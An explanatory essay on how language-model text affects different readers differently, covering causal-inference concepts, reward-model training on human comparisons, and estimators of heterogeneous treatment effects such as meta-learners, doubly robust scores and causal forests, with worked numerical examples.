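# How generated text affects different readers differently, and whether language models should be optimised for it

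## What it means for one text to affect readers differently

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text how to produce new text. People read its output to learn something, make a decision or feel better. The same passage can help one reader, do nothing for a second and leave a third worse off. For example, a dense answer about a drug interaction may be what a pharmacist wanted but only frighten a patient. Statisticians call this pattern heterogeneous treatment effects. The word "treatment" comes from medicine, and here it means the text.

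Developers usually train a model on human feedback by asking people to judge texts, combining the judgements into one score per text, and adjusting the model until it produces texts with high scores. A single score can't represent that a text helped some readers and harmed others. Researchers disagree about whether training should account for such differences, and much of the disagreement depends on a few ideas from causal inference.

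### One reader, two texts

An *outcome* is whatever someone measures about a reader after they read a text, such as a rating, a changed belief, a correct answer on a quiz, or well-being a month later. A *potential outcome* is the outcome a particular reader would have after reading a particular text, whether or not they ever see it. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) write this as Yᵢ(x) for reader i and text x in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*. Each reader has one potential outcome for every possible text, and almost all of these outcomes stay hypothetical.

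The individual effect of text A on reader i, relative to a control text C, is Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(C), the difference between the reader's outcomes after reading A and after reading C. "The effect of this essay" is therefore undefined until we specify what the reader would have read instead. An essay that looks excellent compared with a blank page might look useless compared with a competent summary. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and credited Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, with first applying this way of thinking to causation.

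The notation also rests on the assumption, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge, that one reader's response does not depend on which texts other people received. This is reasonable for a quiz taken alone, but less reasonable for a political message that friends argue about.

### Why nobody can observe an individual effect

Holland called the central difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, which makes it impossible to observe what she would have scored after spending that year on the standard programme.

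We can compare the two positions of a light switch by trying one and then the other, but only because the result doesn't depend on when we try each position, and trying one doesn't affect the result of the other. Readers don't meet the second condition, because someone who has read text A can't then read text C as a person who never read A. Showing the two texts side by side doesn't solve this, because it produces one choice between them rather than two separate outcomes.

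Researchers can instead estimate the *average effect*, E[Y(A) − Y(C)], where E means the average over all readers. This equals the difference of the averages, E[Y(A)] − E[Y(C)], so researchers can estimate each average from a different group of readers. They give A to some readers at random, give C to others, and subtract the second group's mean from the first's.

An average effect of zero can conceal large effects on individuals. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) illustrates this with a made-up population of 20 members of Zeus's family, stipulating whether each would die with a heart transplant and whether each would die without one. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant, and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. A randomised trial, however large,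 would find only a death rate of one half in both arms. That result is equally consistent with a transplant that has no effect on anyone and one that kills half the family and saves the other half.

### Groups of readers and the table for texts A and B

The *conditional effect* is the average effect among readers who share some characteristic. It is more specific than the population average but less specific than an individual effect. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, write it as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes under treatment and control and G is a subgroup fixed in advance. The characteristics that define groups are called *covariates*. They are things someone could know about a reader before the reader sees the text, such as age, expertise or prior opinion.

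Splitting Zeus's family by sex shows a difference that the overall average hid. The transplant raises the death rate from 0.4 to 0.6 among the women and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 among the men. But it also saves one of the ten women and kills three of the ten men. Averages over finer groups get closer to the effect on each individual but never reach it.

Suppose four readers in five belong to group M and the rest to group S, and a researcher has compared two texts, A and B, against the same control text. The numbers are made up, and the outcome is measured in points, where higher is better.

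| Readers | Share | Effect of text A | Effect of text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group M | 80% | +10 | +5 |
| Group S | 20% | −10 | +5 |
| All readers (average) | 100% | +6 | +5 |

The bottom row shows the weighted averages. Text A averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and text B averages 5 because it adds 5 points in both groups. Text A is one point ahead of B on average, 5 points ahead in group M and 15 points behind in group S.

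That single point depends on who the readers are. If p is the share of readers in M, text A's average effect is 20p − 10, so A beats B only when M makes up more than 75% of readers, and A is worse than the control text when M makes up less than 50%. Hernán and Robins write that there is generally no such thing as the average effect of a treatment, only its average effect in a population with a particular mix of people. A well-run experiment can therefore mislead if its sample has a different mix from the population of interest. The clinical primer *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* gives the example of a study of smoking and gum disease that recruits only people who see a dentist regularly. They tend to have good oral hygiene, and if smoking does less damage in such people, the study will understate smoking's effect in everyone else. Similarly, a developer whose paid raters are 80% M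 but whose users are 60% M would pick text A, even though it gives those users 2 points on average and B would give them 5.

Whether an effect differs between groups can also depend on how it is measured. In another of Hernán and Robins's examples, a treatment raises a risk from 0.8 to 0.9 in one group and from 0.1 to 0.2 in another. The difference is 0.1 in both groups, but the ratio is about 1.1 in the first and 2 in the second. A reversal of sign, like text A's, shows up on both scales.

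### Modifiers, confounders and preferences

A covariate is an *effect modifier* if the size or direction of a text's effect varies with it. In the table, group membership is an effect modifier, at least for text A. An effect modifier need not cause the difference. Hernán and Robins note that if surgeons were better in Greece than in Rome, a patient's nationality would predict the effect of an operation, but the difference would be due to the quality of surgery. Likewise, age might predict who benefits from an explanation of pensions only because older readers already know the vocabulary.

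*Confounding* is a different problem. It occurs when something influences both which text a reader sees and how the reader responds, and it can make a text appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose there are equal numbers of experts and novices, and experts score 80 on a quiz and novices 50, whatever they read. If nine in ten experts pick a technical article and nine in ten novices pick a plain one, readers of the technical article will average 77 and readers of the plain one 53. The technical article will look 24 points better, even though it didn't change anyone's score.

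The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls effect modification "entirely different from confounding". The concepts are different, but one covariate can be both a confounder and an effect modifier, which is probably why people mix them up. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe medical experts who use a language model and rate its answers. Experts ask about niche topics and so receive answers full of jargon; they also like jargon more than laypeople do. When users write their own prompts, expertise influences both the text they see and the rating they give, so it confounds the effect of the text on the rating. If researchers assign prompts at random, expertise no longer influences which text users see, and the confounding disappears. The effect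 modification remains, because experts still like jargon more than laypeople do.

The third distinction is between what readers prefer and what a text does to them. Two pupils may learn the same amount from an explanation that one enjoyed and the other found tedious. Or both may love a flattering summary that teaches one and misleads the other. Advertisers face a similar problem. *Uplift Modeling* (Moraes, Proença and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial from the travel site Booking.com, separates "voluntary buyers", who would purchase with or without a promotion, from "persuadables", who purchase only because of it. The voluntary buyers like the product, but the promotion has no effect on whether they buy it.

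A stated preference is also an outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers as the treatment and the reader's choice as the response. This is fine if the choice is what one cares about, but it is a mistake to assume without checking that the choice measures learning, health or accurate belief. Asking readers to score a single text doesn't by itself solve this problem. Lin and colleagues use such scores for their training method, causal preference optimisation, and two of their examples, Reddit upvotes and Amazon ratings, still record approval.

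### How training on human feedback works

The usual procedure starts with *comparisons*. A person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and assume that each answer has a hidden numerical reward, r, that governs how often people pick it. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

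P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. This means we can't tell from comparisons whether both answers were good or both were terrible.

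Next, developers train a *reward model*, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They adjust it to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. A basic reward model receives no information about who made each choice.

Suppose every reader in the table compares A with B and picks the one that does more for them. Readers in M pick A and readers in S pick B. A wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model fits a lead of ln 4, about 1.39, for A. It would fit the same lead if readers in S lost a thousand points from text A instead of ten, because each choice records only which text won, not by how much.

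The language model is the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each text it might produce. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons. Ideally, a developer would raise what Lin and colleagues call the policy's *value*, the expected outcome when a random reader gets a random text from the policy. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for this value.

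Since the stand-in is imperfect, developers normally add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. Otherwise the policy can drift towards strange texts that the reward model has never met and scores too highly. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of log(policy probability ÷ reference probability)

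where the averages run over texts the policy produces and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best policy under this formula multiplies each text's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Take a reference model that produces A and B equally often. With β = 1, the lead of ln 4 makes the trained policy produce A 80% of the time; with β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise to about a million to one. Neither setting steers text A towards group M. At β = 1 a reader in S still gets A four times out of five.

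Confounding can also affect this pipeline. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar added synthetic labels to a public set of comparisons to simulate some labellers who judged helpfulness and others who judged harmlessness. When each kind of labeller saw only prompts typical of their own objective, all three reward models scored just below 55% on prompts of the other type, where guessing would give 50%, even though the models had the labeller's objective as an input. The data lacked *overlap*, the condition that every kind of reader has some chance of seeing every kind of text. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts.

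Better data would not settle how the training *objective*, the quantity that training tries to maximise, should account for differences like those in the table for A and B. Developers could maximise the average effect of a single text by giving everyone A, for an average of 6. They could tailor the text by giving A to group M and B to group S, for an average of 9. To protect every group, they could maximise the effect in whichever group fares worst, which selects text B. Or they could leave the differences between M and S out of the objective, so that training doesn't reward the model for acting on them.

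## How effects are estimated for different kinds of reader

The effects of texts A and B on groups M and S came from a made-up table. To estimate real effects, a researcher can run a trial that gives text A to a random half of N readers and the control text C to the rest. The researcher records each reader's covariates x, assignment W (1 for text A, 0 for text C) and outcome Y.

With one covariate that takes two values, the researcher can compare the two arms' mean outcomes within each group. This stops working when the covariates include age, education, prior opinion and twenty survey answers, because few readers match on all of them. Estimators for this case combine data from similar readers, and each way of combining it has its own typical error.

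The mean outcome of readers with covariates x is μ₁(x) under A and μ₀(x) under C. The conditional effect is τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). The assignment probability e(x) is the chance that a reader with covariates x gets text A, which is ½ for everyone in this trial. A hat marks an estimate.

### One outcome model or two

Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, compare several recipes into which a researcher can plug any prediction algorithm. The S-learner ("S" for single) fits one model of the outcome, with W as an input alongside the covariates. It then predicts each reader's outcome twice, once with W set to 1 and once with W set to 0:

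τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

The algorithm treats W like any other input. It is fitted to predict outcomes, and a reader's background often predicts the outcome far better than the text does, so the fitted model may barely use W. This biases the estimated effects towards zero. Künzel and colleagues found this when they reanalysed a trial of ten-minute doorstep conversations meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The average effect among 501 people was 0.22 on a tolerance scale, with a standard error of 0.072. Yet the S-learner, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees), produced hardly any estimates that differed significantly from zero. This bias is helpful when most readers really are unaffected, and the S-learner did best in simulations of that kind.

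The T-learner ("T" for two) fits μ̂₁ on readers of A only and μ̂₀ on readers of C only, then subtracts μ̂₀ from μ̂₁. Fitting separate models ensures that W isn't ignored, but the models make different errors, which the subtraction turns into apparent differences between readers. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) gives the example of the lasso, a linear regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise. Suppose each extra year of education adds 1 point to a quiz score under either text, so education doesn't change the effect. If the lasso shrinks that coefficient to 0.6 in a small arm that read A and to 0.9 in a large arm that read C, the T-learner's estimate of A's effect will fall by 0.3 points for each extra year of education. The T-learner does well when outcomes under the two texts follow unrelated patterns, because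 pooling the arms would then gain nothing.

The X-learner, which Künzel and colleagues introduced, starts with the same two models but uses them to fill in each reader's missing outcome. For a reader of A, the imputed effect is Y − μ̂₀(x), the observed outcome minus a prediction of what text C would have produced. For a reader of C, it is μ̂₁(x) − Y. The researcher regresses the imputed effects on the covariates in each arm separately, which gives τ̂₁ from readers of A and τ̂₀ from readers of C, and blends the two:

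τ̂(x) = ê(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − ê(x)) τ̂₁(x)

The weights matter when one arm is much larger than the other. If only 1% of readers saw A, μ̂₀ is estimated from plenty of data and μ̂₁ from very little. The imputed effects for readers of A use only μ̂₀, and the formula gives them 99% of the weight. The second regression can also be simple even when the outcome models are complicated, which helps if effects vary less than outcomes do.

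A trial of a fixed text shows how much the importance of the choice of recipe depends on sample size. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, researchers sent 38,218 registered voters a letter that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records, and compared them with 191,243 voters in a control group. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points. With that many people and only seven covariates, the choice of recipe hardly mattered, and the S-learner's and T-learner's estimates had a correlation of 0.99. Künzel and colleagues then simulated smaller trials, in which the X-learner came first and the T-learner last, even though the simulations took the T-learner's own estimates as the truth.

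### Removing what is already predictable

The R-learner, from Nie and Wager, starts by subtracting everything about the outcome that doesn't depend on which text a reader got. Write the outcome as Y = μ₀(x) + Wτ(x) + noise. Averaged over both arms, readers with covariates x have a mean outcome of m(x) = μ₀(x) + e(x)τ(x). Subtracting the second line from the first removes μ₀:

Y − m(x) = (W − e(x)) τ(x) + noise

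The left side is the difference between the reader's outcome and what we would expect without knowing which text they were given. The bracket is the difference between the assignment and its expected value. To estimate τ, the researcher first fits m̂ and ê, then chooses the function τ that minimises the average of [(Y − m̂(x)) − (W − ê(x)) τ(x)]², usually with a penalty on complexity. The predictions for each reader must come from models that were not trained on that reader's data, a practice called *cross-fitting*.

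The assignment probabilities can matter even in a randomised trial. Nie and Wager used data from a trial of get-out-the-vote phone calls in which the chance of being assigned a call varied by state and by how competitive the election was. In a plain comparison of the two arms, a call appears to have raised turnout by 4 percentage points. Once the analysis accounts for the different rates, any effect must be smaller than 1 point.

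In their simulations, the R-learner did especially well when confounding was complicated and the effect was simple. In a simulated randomised trial, all the methods did reasonably well. Their paper also proves that, when the R-learner uses penalised kernel regression and the errors in m̂ and ê shrink faster than N^(−1/4), the guarantee on its accuracy is as good as it would be if m and e were known exactly.

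### The doubly robust score

The doubly robust learner builds a score for each reader whose average equals the conditional effect, and then regresses that score on the covariates. To construct it, begin with the outcome model's prediction under text A, μ̂₁(x). The prediction may be wrong, and only readers who saw A reveal by how much. They make up a fraction e(x) of readers with those covariates, so each observed error has to count 1/ê(x) times to stand in for everybody:

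φ₁ = μ̂₁(x) + W (Y − μ̂₁(x)) / ê(x)

For text C, the corresponding quantity is

φ₀ = μ̂₀(x) + (1 − W)(Y − μ̂₀(x)) / (1 − ê(x))

and the score is φ = φ₁ − φ₀.

To see why this works, take the average of φ₁ over readers with the same covariates. A fraction e(x) of them have W = 1, and their outcomes average μ₁(x). So the average of φ₁ is μ̂₁ + (e/ê)(μ₁ − μ̂₁). Subtracting the true value μ₁ leaves

bias of φ₁ = (μ̂₁ − μ₁)(ê − e) / ê

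This is the product of two errors. The first bracket is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the assignment probability is right. The same algebra for φ₀ gives (μ̂₀ − μ₀)(e − ê)/(1 − ê), so φ is unbiased if either the outcome model or the assignment probability is right.

Suppose readers of a certain kind would average 60 points after text A, but the outcome model predicts 50. With the correct assignment probability of 0.5, the correction adds the missing 10 points. If the researcher wrongly used 0.4, the correction would add 12.5 and the estimate would be 62.5, which is still much closer to 60 than the model's prediction. In a randomised trial, the researcher set the probabilities and knows them, so a poor outcome model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

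Single scores are very noisy. Suppose the model predicts 60 under A and 50 under C for two similar readers who both saw A, and their actual outcomes are 75 and 45. Their scores are then 10 + 15/0.5 = 40 and 10 − 15/0.5 = −20. These average 10, but neither is a believable effect on a person.

Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, analyses a version that fits the assignment model on one part of the data, the outcome models on a second and the regression of scores on a third. The parts can then swap roles so that every reader's data is used. Without this separation, an outcome model that had memorised its training data would have no errors left to correct, and the score would reduce to the T-learner's subtraction. Kennedy shows that the procedure's extra squared error, over that of an analyst who could see both potential outcomes, is at most a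 multiple of the assignment model's squared error times the outcome models' squared error.

He also simulates a case in which the treatment has no effect on anyone, the outcome is a jagged function of the covariate, and the share of people treated jumps from 10% to 90% halfway along the covariate's range. The T-learner's subtraction produces a jagged effect curve, although the true effect is zero everywhere. Weighting outcomes by assignment probabilities removes most of the bias by itself, and the doubly robust methods reduce the variance of that weighting by a factor of nearly 20.

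In a trial with two equal arms, the R-learner and the doubly robust learner are the same calculation. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) writes the R-learner as a regression of (Y − m̂)/(W − ê) on the covariates, with weights (W − ê)². When ê is ½, all the weights are equal, and the quantity is 2(Y − m̂) for readers of A and −2(Y − m̂) for readers of C. If m̂ is the average of μ̂₁ and μ̂₀, the doubly robust score simplifies to the same quantity. The methods differ only when the assignment probabilities vary. When nearly all readers of one kind saw the same text, the R-learner gives those readers little weight, while the doubly robust score divides by a number close to zero and becomes very noisy.

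### Causal forests

Wager and Athey's causal forest changes the prediction algorithm itself. An ordinary regression tree repeatedly splits readers into smaller groups, choosing each split so that outcomes within a group are similar. Künzel and colleagues compare the methods by where their trees split on W. An S-learner's tree can split on W at any point or not at all, a T-learner's splits on it first, and a causal forest's trees always split on it last. Each tree in a causal forest therefore groups readers by covariates alone, then subtracts the mean outcome under C from the mean under A within each final group. The splitting criterion must also change, to favour covariates that separate readers with different effects. The forest averages the estimates from many such trees.

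An "honest" tree uses some readers to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects. If the same readers were used for both, a split could separate out a few readers of A who scored well by chance, and their luck would be counted as an effect.

Causal forests suit effects that jump at a threshold. Nie and Wager compared them with BART, another method based on many trees, in simulated randomised trials of 10,000 people. The forest did better when the effect jumped abruptly, at least when outcomes weren't too noisy, and BART did slightly better when the effect changed smoothly. When the effect changed smoothly and outcomes were very noisy, neither method did much better than assuming that the effect was the same for everyone.

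### How many readers it takes

Suppose the outcome has the same variance, s², in every group and arm. Each arm of the trial has N/2 readers, so each arm's mean has variance 2s²/N, and the estimated average effect has variance 4s²/N.

If we split the readers into two equal groups to test whether the effect differs between them, each group contains N/2 readers. The estimated effect in each group then has variance 8s²/N, and the difference between the two estimates has variance 16s²/N. This is four times the variance of the estimated average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many readers as detecting the average effect itself. The number of readers needed also grows with the inverse square of the size we want to detect, so a difference half as large as the average effect takes 16 times as many.

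Unequal groups make this worse. With an 80/20 split, the effects in the two groups have variances of 5s²/N and 20s²/N, so the difference between them has a variance of 25s²/N, which is 6.25 times that of the average effect. The table gives the numbers for an outcome with a standard deviation of 25 points. It uses the common standard of an 80% chance of detection in a 5% significance test, which requires a true value about 2.8 times its standard error.

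| Quantity | True size | Variance | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 5 points | 4s²/N | 784 |
| Difference between equal groups | 5 points | 16s²/N | 3,136 |
| Difference between equal groups | 2.5 points | 16s²/N | 12,544 |
| Difference between 80/20 groups | 5 points | 25s²/N | 4,900 |
| Difference between 80/20 groups | 2.5 points | 25s²/N | 19,600 |

These ratios assume that effects differ between groups by no more than the average effect. Texts A and B were an extreme example that violates this assumption. A trial comparing A directly with B would need about 307 readers to detect the 20-point difference between the effects in M and S, but 19,600 to detect A's 1-point average advantage. When a text helps some readers and harms others by similar amounts, it can be much easier to learn that the effects differ than to learn which text is better on average.

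Covariates that predict the outcome well reduce the number of participants a study needs. In the doorstep trial, a survey taken beforehand explained 77% of the variance in the control group's later answers. If that figure held up in new data, each participant provided about as much information as four without a survey. But the trial was still small for studying differences between groups. Its average effect had a standard error of 0.072, so the difference between two groups of equal size would have a standard error of about 0.144. To be statistically significant, that difference would need to reach 0.28, which is larger than the average effect. Künzel and colleagues report strong evidence that only some participants responded to the conversations, while the original researchers, using linear models, found no evidence of differences. With 501 people, I would want a second trial before relying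 on either result.

### Checking that estimated variation is real

All these estimators return a spread of effects even when the text affects everyone equally. Testing covariates one at a time doesn't solve this, because with 20 unrelated covariates, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

The basic safeguard is to fit the estimator on some readers and check it on others. Chernozhukov, Demirer, Duflo and Fernández-Val developed a procedure for this that works with any estimator. The researcher fits the model on half the trial, predicts an effect for each reader in the other half, and sorts those readers into, say, five groups by predicted effect. Because readers were randomly assigned to A or C, the difference in mean outcomes within each group is an unbiased estimate of that group's effect, even if the predictions were bad. If the model found real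 variation, the measured effect should be larger in the group with the highest predictions than in the group with the lowest.

This check takes a lot of data. Each group contains a tenth of the original readers, so the difference between the top and bottom groups has variance 80s²/N, 20 times that of the average effect. If the standard deviation s is 25 points, a trial of 10,000 readers could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. The result also depends on how the data are randomly split, so the procedure repeats the split many times and reports medians.

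Other checks measure whether a ranking places the readers who benefit most at the top. *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (Feng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the *lift at k*, which is the effect among the top fraction k of readers minus the average effect over all readers. If a rule ranks everyone in group M above everyone in group S for text A, the effect is 10 points among the top 80% and 6 points overall, so the lift at 0.8 is 4 points. Yadlowsky and colleagues' rank-weighted measures average the lift over every possible k, so no single cut-off is needed. The plain average is about 3.6 points for this rule and zero for a random ranking. A second version, related to the Qini score that marketers use, gives more weight to larger k. A result near zero doesn't prove that the effect is uniform, since another ranking might still reveal differences.

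These measures can themselves be very noisy. Feng and colleagues at the retailer JD.com compared two models on a pricing trial with about a million records. The new model raised the mean lift at 0.3 from 0.106 to 0.258, but the change ranged from −0.71 to +0.52 across five training runs and was not statistically significant. The estimated value of acting on each model's recommendations was almost the same, 7.10 for the new model and 7.15 for the old one.

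The R-learner's squared error on new readers can help researchers choose between estimators. Nie and Wager added a known artificial effect to the phone-call data and compared the lasso with boosting, which combines many small trees. The lasso's R-learner error on held-out people was only slightly lower, 0.1781 against 0.1783, because most of that error is noise in the outcome that no estimate of the effect can remove. But the lasso's estimates of the effect itself had less than half the squared error of boosting's.

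### Outcomes that can only be compared

Every method so far requires subtracting one outcome from another, but some outcomes can only be ranked. For example, there is no natural number of points for being misled about a drug dose. A researcher might instead decide that being misled is worse than any amount of boredom, and compare enjoyment only between readers who both got the dose right.

Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, define an effect for such cases. Choose a rule w(y | y′) that gives 1 if outcome y is better than y′, ½ if they tie and 0 if it is worse. The conditional preference-based treatment effect is

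CPTE(x) = E[w(Yᵢ(1) | Yⱼ(0)) | Xᵢ = Xⱼ = x], with i and j different readers

The CPTE is the probability that a random reader who saw text A has a better outcome than a random reader with the same covariates who saw text C, counting ties as half. If it is above ½, text A is the better choice for readers of that kind. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) shows that, without ties, the loss from a wrong choice is |2 × CPTE − 1|, so a mistake matters little when the CPTE is 0.51 and a lot when it is 0.9. If w is instead y − y′, the CPTE is the ordinary conditional effect.

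Parnas and colleagues estimate it by finding the k readers of A and the k readers of C whose covariates are closest to x, comparing every pair, and averaging the results. They also give methods that model the whole distribution of outcomes under each text, and a correction similar in spirit to the doubly robust score.

The definition compares different people because nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. This makes no difference to the ordinary effect, but it can matter here. Suppose three readers with the same covariates would score 1, 2 and 3 after text C, and 2, 3 and 0 after text A. Text A is better for two of the three. But if every A score is paired with every C score, A wins three of the nine pairs and ties two. Counting ties as half, the CPTE is 4/9, so the rule picks C. Parnas and colleagues prove that comparing different people agrees with comparing each person's own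 two outcomes if the covariates include everything that could make one reader's outcome better than another's, but they accept that researchers often won't know all of these factors. In their simulations, a link between a person's two potential outcomes badly distorted the estimated value of a policy but barely changed which policy the method chose.

The CPTE can also disagree with the average effect. If text C leaves everyone at 50 points, while A takes nine readers in ten to 49 and the tenth to 70, the average effect is +1.1, which favours A, but the CPTE is 0.1, which favours C. Parnas and colleagues regard the average as misleading in such cases, and their policies beat policies based on averages in simulations, including one built from a trial of school class sizes. But they scored the policies by how often the chosen option won, which is what their method is designed to maximise. Someone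 who cares about the tenth reader's 20 points would judge differently. Like the comparisons used to train reward models, a CPTE built on wins and losses leaves out how much each reader gained or lost.

### When a description of the reader reveals the text

Researchers often know readers mainly through writing, such as a profile, old posts or past conversations with a chatbot. A language model can turn this writing into numerical covariates. This can cause problems if some of the writing dates from after the trial began, because randomisation makes the assignment independent of everything that came before it, but not of what readers write afterwards. Researchers call it *treatment leakage* when a description contains clues about which text the reader saw.

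Suppose text A adds 10 points to the scores of half its readers and does nothing for the rest, and the readers it helped mention it in a post the next day. If those posts end up in the descriptions, everyone who mentioned the text saw A, so there is no overlap and nobody to compare them with. The readers who didn't post are everyone who saw C and the readers A didn't help. These two groups have the same outcomes, so the estimated effect for readers who didn't post is zero. New readers haven't posted about the text yet, so a system using this model would estimate that A has no effect on any of them, when its average effect is 5 points.

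Feng and colleagues study the equivalent problem in pricing, where someone might add "clearance" to a product's title after deciding to discount it. Their method penalises the model when its internal summary of the inputs makes the treatment easy to guess. They tested it by adding an artificial clue to data from an email marketing trial. The clue's correlation with treatment stayed at about 0.7, but its correlation with the outcome fell from 0.74 in training to about 0.06 at evaluation. The penalty raised the ranking score from −0.066 to 0.113, while a generic penalty on large weights didn't help.

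This is weak evidence that the method recovers true effects. The clue was a single number rather than a passage of text. The treatment could still be inferred from it during evaluation, so comparisons within the groups the model ranked highest were no longer fair random ones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that the penalty cannot make text written after assignment a valid covariate. A trial can avoid the problem by saving each reader's description before assigning the texts and giving the model nothing written later.

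## The added difficulties when the treatment is a text

A trial of two fixed texts can give each one to hundreds of readers, but a language model may write a new text for every request, so that each text has only one reader. Even collections of human writing tend to have few readers per text. The main example in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) is an experiment in which 1,886 voters each rated up to four of 1,246 politicians' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100, which gives about six ratings per biography. If ratings have the standard deviation of 25 points assumed earlier, a comparison of two biographies has a standard error of about 14 points and can reliably detect only differences of 40 points or more.

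Overlap fails too. When a text appears once among thousands, a reader's chance of getting it is close to zero, and the doubly robust score divides by that chance. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, add that even if someone could estimate the effect of one exact text, the estimate would often be useless. An instructor who wants more students can't learn much from the best course description in the catalogue, because it describes someone else's course. She needs to know which features of a description attract students.

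Most methods therefore estimate the effect of a feature that many texts share, such as a warm tone or a worked example. This provides enough readers to compare texts that have the feature with texts that don't. But features tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and readers may not perceive the feature that the writer intended.

### Latent features and latent overlap

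Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out what has to be true for results to carry over to texts nobody has rated. They assume that a short list of features captures everything about a prompt and an answer that affects the reader's reward. They call this *latent sufficiency*, "latent" because a model usually has to infer the features. They also assume *latent overlap*, which means that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. Ten yes-or-no features have only 1,024 combinations, far fewer than the number of possible texts. If both assumptions hold and nothing influences both which texts readers see and what they choose, the expected choice between two new answers is the average choice between observed answers with the same features.

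The list must include features of the prompt, because the prompt can change which answer features are desirable. A good summary is more concise than a good short story, so a model without information about the task would learn a level of concision that suits neither.

Latent overlap is weak when features are strongly correlated. Suppose readers care about whether an answer is truthful and whether it follows instructions. We can learn which feature matters more only from comparisons in which the features conflict, because an answer that is better on both counts would be preferred whichever mattered more. If the differences between answers on the two features follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting comparisons is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50% when ρ is zero, 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9.

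Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers. They generated choices from a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and hid both scores from the reward model. They then trained it on sets of 15,000 comparisons with different correlations.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar comparisons | Accuracy on conflicting comparisons |
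|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the whole dataset is 0.63, so the third row is the realistic one. A developer who tested only on similar comparisons would hardly notice a problem. The experiment used one reward for everybody, so it doesn't measure differences between readers.

### Natural and isolated effects

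When features of a text occur together, "the effect of a warm tone" can mean two things. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, define the *natural effect* of a feature as the difference in average response between texts that have it and texts that don't, with other features varying as they usually do. The *isolated effect* keeps the rest of the text the same. Suppose a warm tone adds 2 points to a quiz score and a worked example adds 6. If 80% of warm texts and 30% of cold texts contain an example, the natural effect of warmth is 2 + 6 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 points, while its isolated effect is 2. The natural effect is the relevant one for choosing between existing texts, but a writer who is changing only the tone needs the isolated effect.

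*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) estimates isolated effects with a version of the doubly robust score. The rest of the text replaces the reader's covariates, and the assignment probability e becomes the probability that a text has the feature, given the rest of its content. The researcher also has to choose which distribution of the remaining content to average over. It could come from all texts in the collection or only from those with the feature. The second option is easier because it requires only that texts with the feature could have lacked it.

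No model can use everything in the rest of the text, so it works from a compressed representation, and whatever the compression leaves out can bias the estimate. Lin and colleagues propose two diagnostics, and lower is better for both. *Fidelity*, σ², is the average squared error of the outcome model. *Overlap*, ν², is the average squared weight in the doubly robust correction. Texts with the feature have weight 1/e and texts without it have weight −1/(1 − e), so for a given value of e the average squared weight is 1/e + 1/(1 − e). This is 4 when the rest of the text gives no clue about the feature (e = 0.5) and 21 when it makes the feature 95% likely. The bias then satisfies

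|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

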